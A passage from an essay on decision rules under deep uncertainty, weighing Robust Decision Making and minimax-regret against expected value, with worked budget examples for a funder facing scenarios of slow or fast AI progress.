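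Defenders of RDM can reply that the conditions for failure don't depend on how the futures are spaced. The $5 billion programme has the same break-even point however many futures lie on each side of it. People who can't agree on probabilities may also find it easier to agree on a list of futures, since anyone can add one without accepting anyone else's odds. And the analyst can introduce probabilities openly at the end, when the board only has to decide whether fast progress is more or less likely than 8%.

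These replies are convincing when the aim is to find out where a plan fails. They are less convincing when the funder needs a rule to pick one plan, because a single extreme future or unattractive option can change the result. Longer lists don't fully solve this problem, because they still leave out true surprises, and Lempert himself says that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised". This is a reason to keep some money uncommitted, whichever rule the funder uses.

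### When expected value is the better guide

Expected value can still be useful under deep uncertainty, though some advocates of these methods claim otherwise. The calculations above of what information and flexibility are worth both relied on probabilities, and Mengesha accepts that spending on prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk.

A foundation that makes many small, independent grants should generally use expected value. Suppose it funds 100 projects, each with a 10% chance of returning 20 times its cost and otherwise nothing. Under a worst-case rule, it would reject them all, because each may fail. Yet together they return twice their cost on average, and the chance that all 100 fail is about 0.003%. The case for expected value is weaker if the projects depend on the same assumption about AI, since they could then fail together.

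Expected value is also better when everyone agrees that the bad future is very unlikely. With a 98% chance of slow progress and a 1% chance of each of the other two futures, the low budget has an expected loss of 2.3 and the medium budget 4.2. The regret rule would still choose the medium budget, however small the chance of fast progress became.

The argument for robustness is strongest when a decision is large, hard to reverse and shared by people with different views. Even then, it helps to calculate the expected loss under each person's probabilities before turning to another decision rule. In the loss table, the medium budget is best for anyone who puts slow progress below 50% and fast progress below 37.5%. A board member who gives fast progress a 10% chance and another who gives it a 35% chance can therefore vote for the same budget, provided both put slow progress below 50%.
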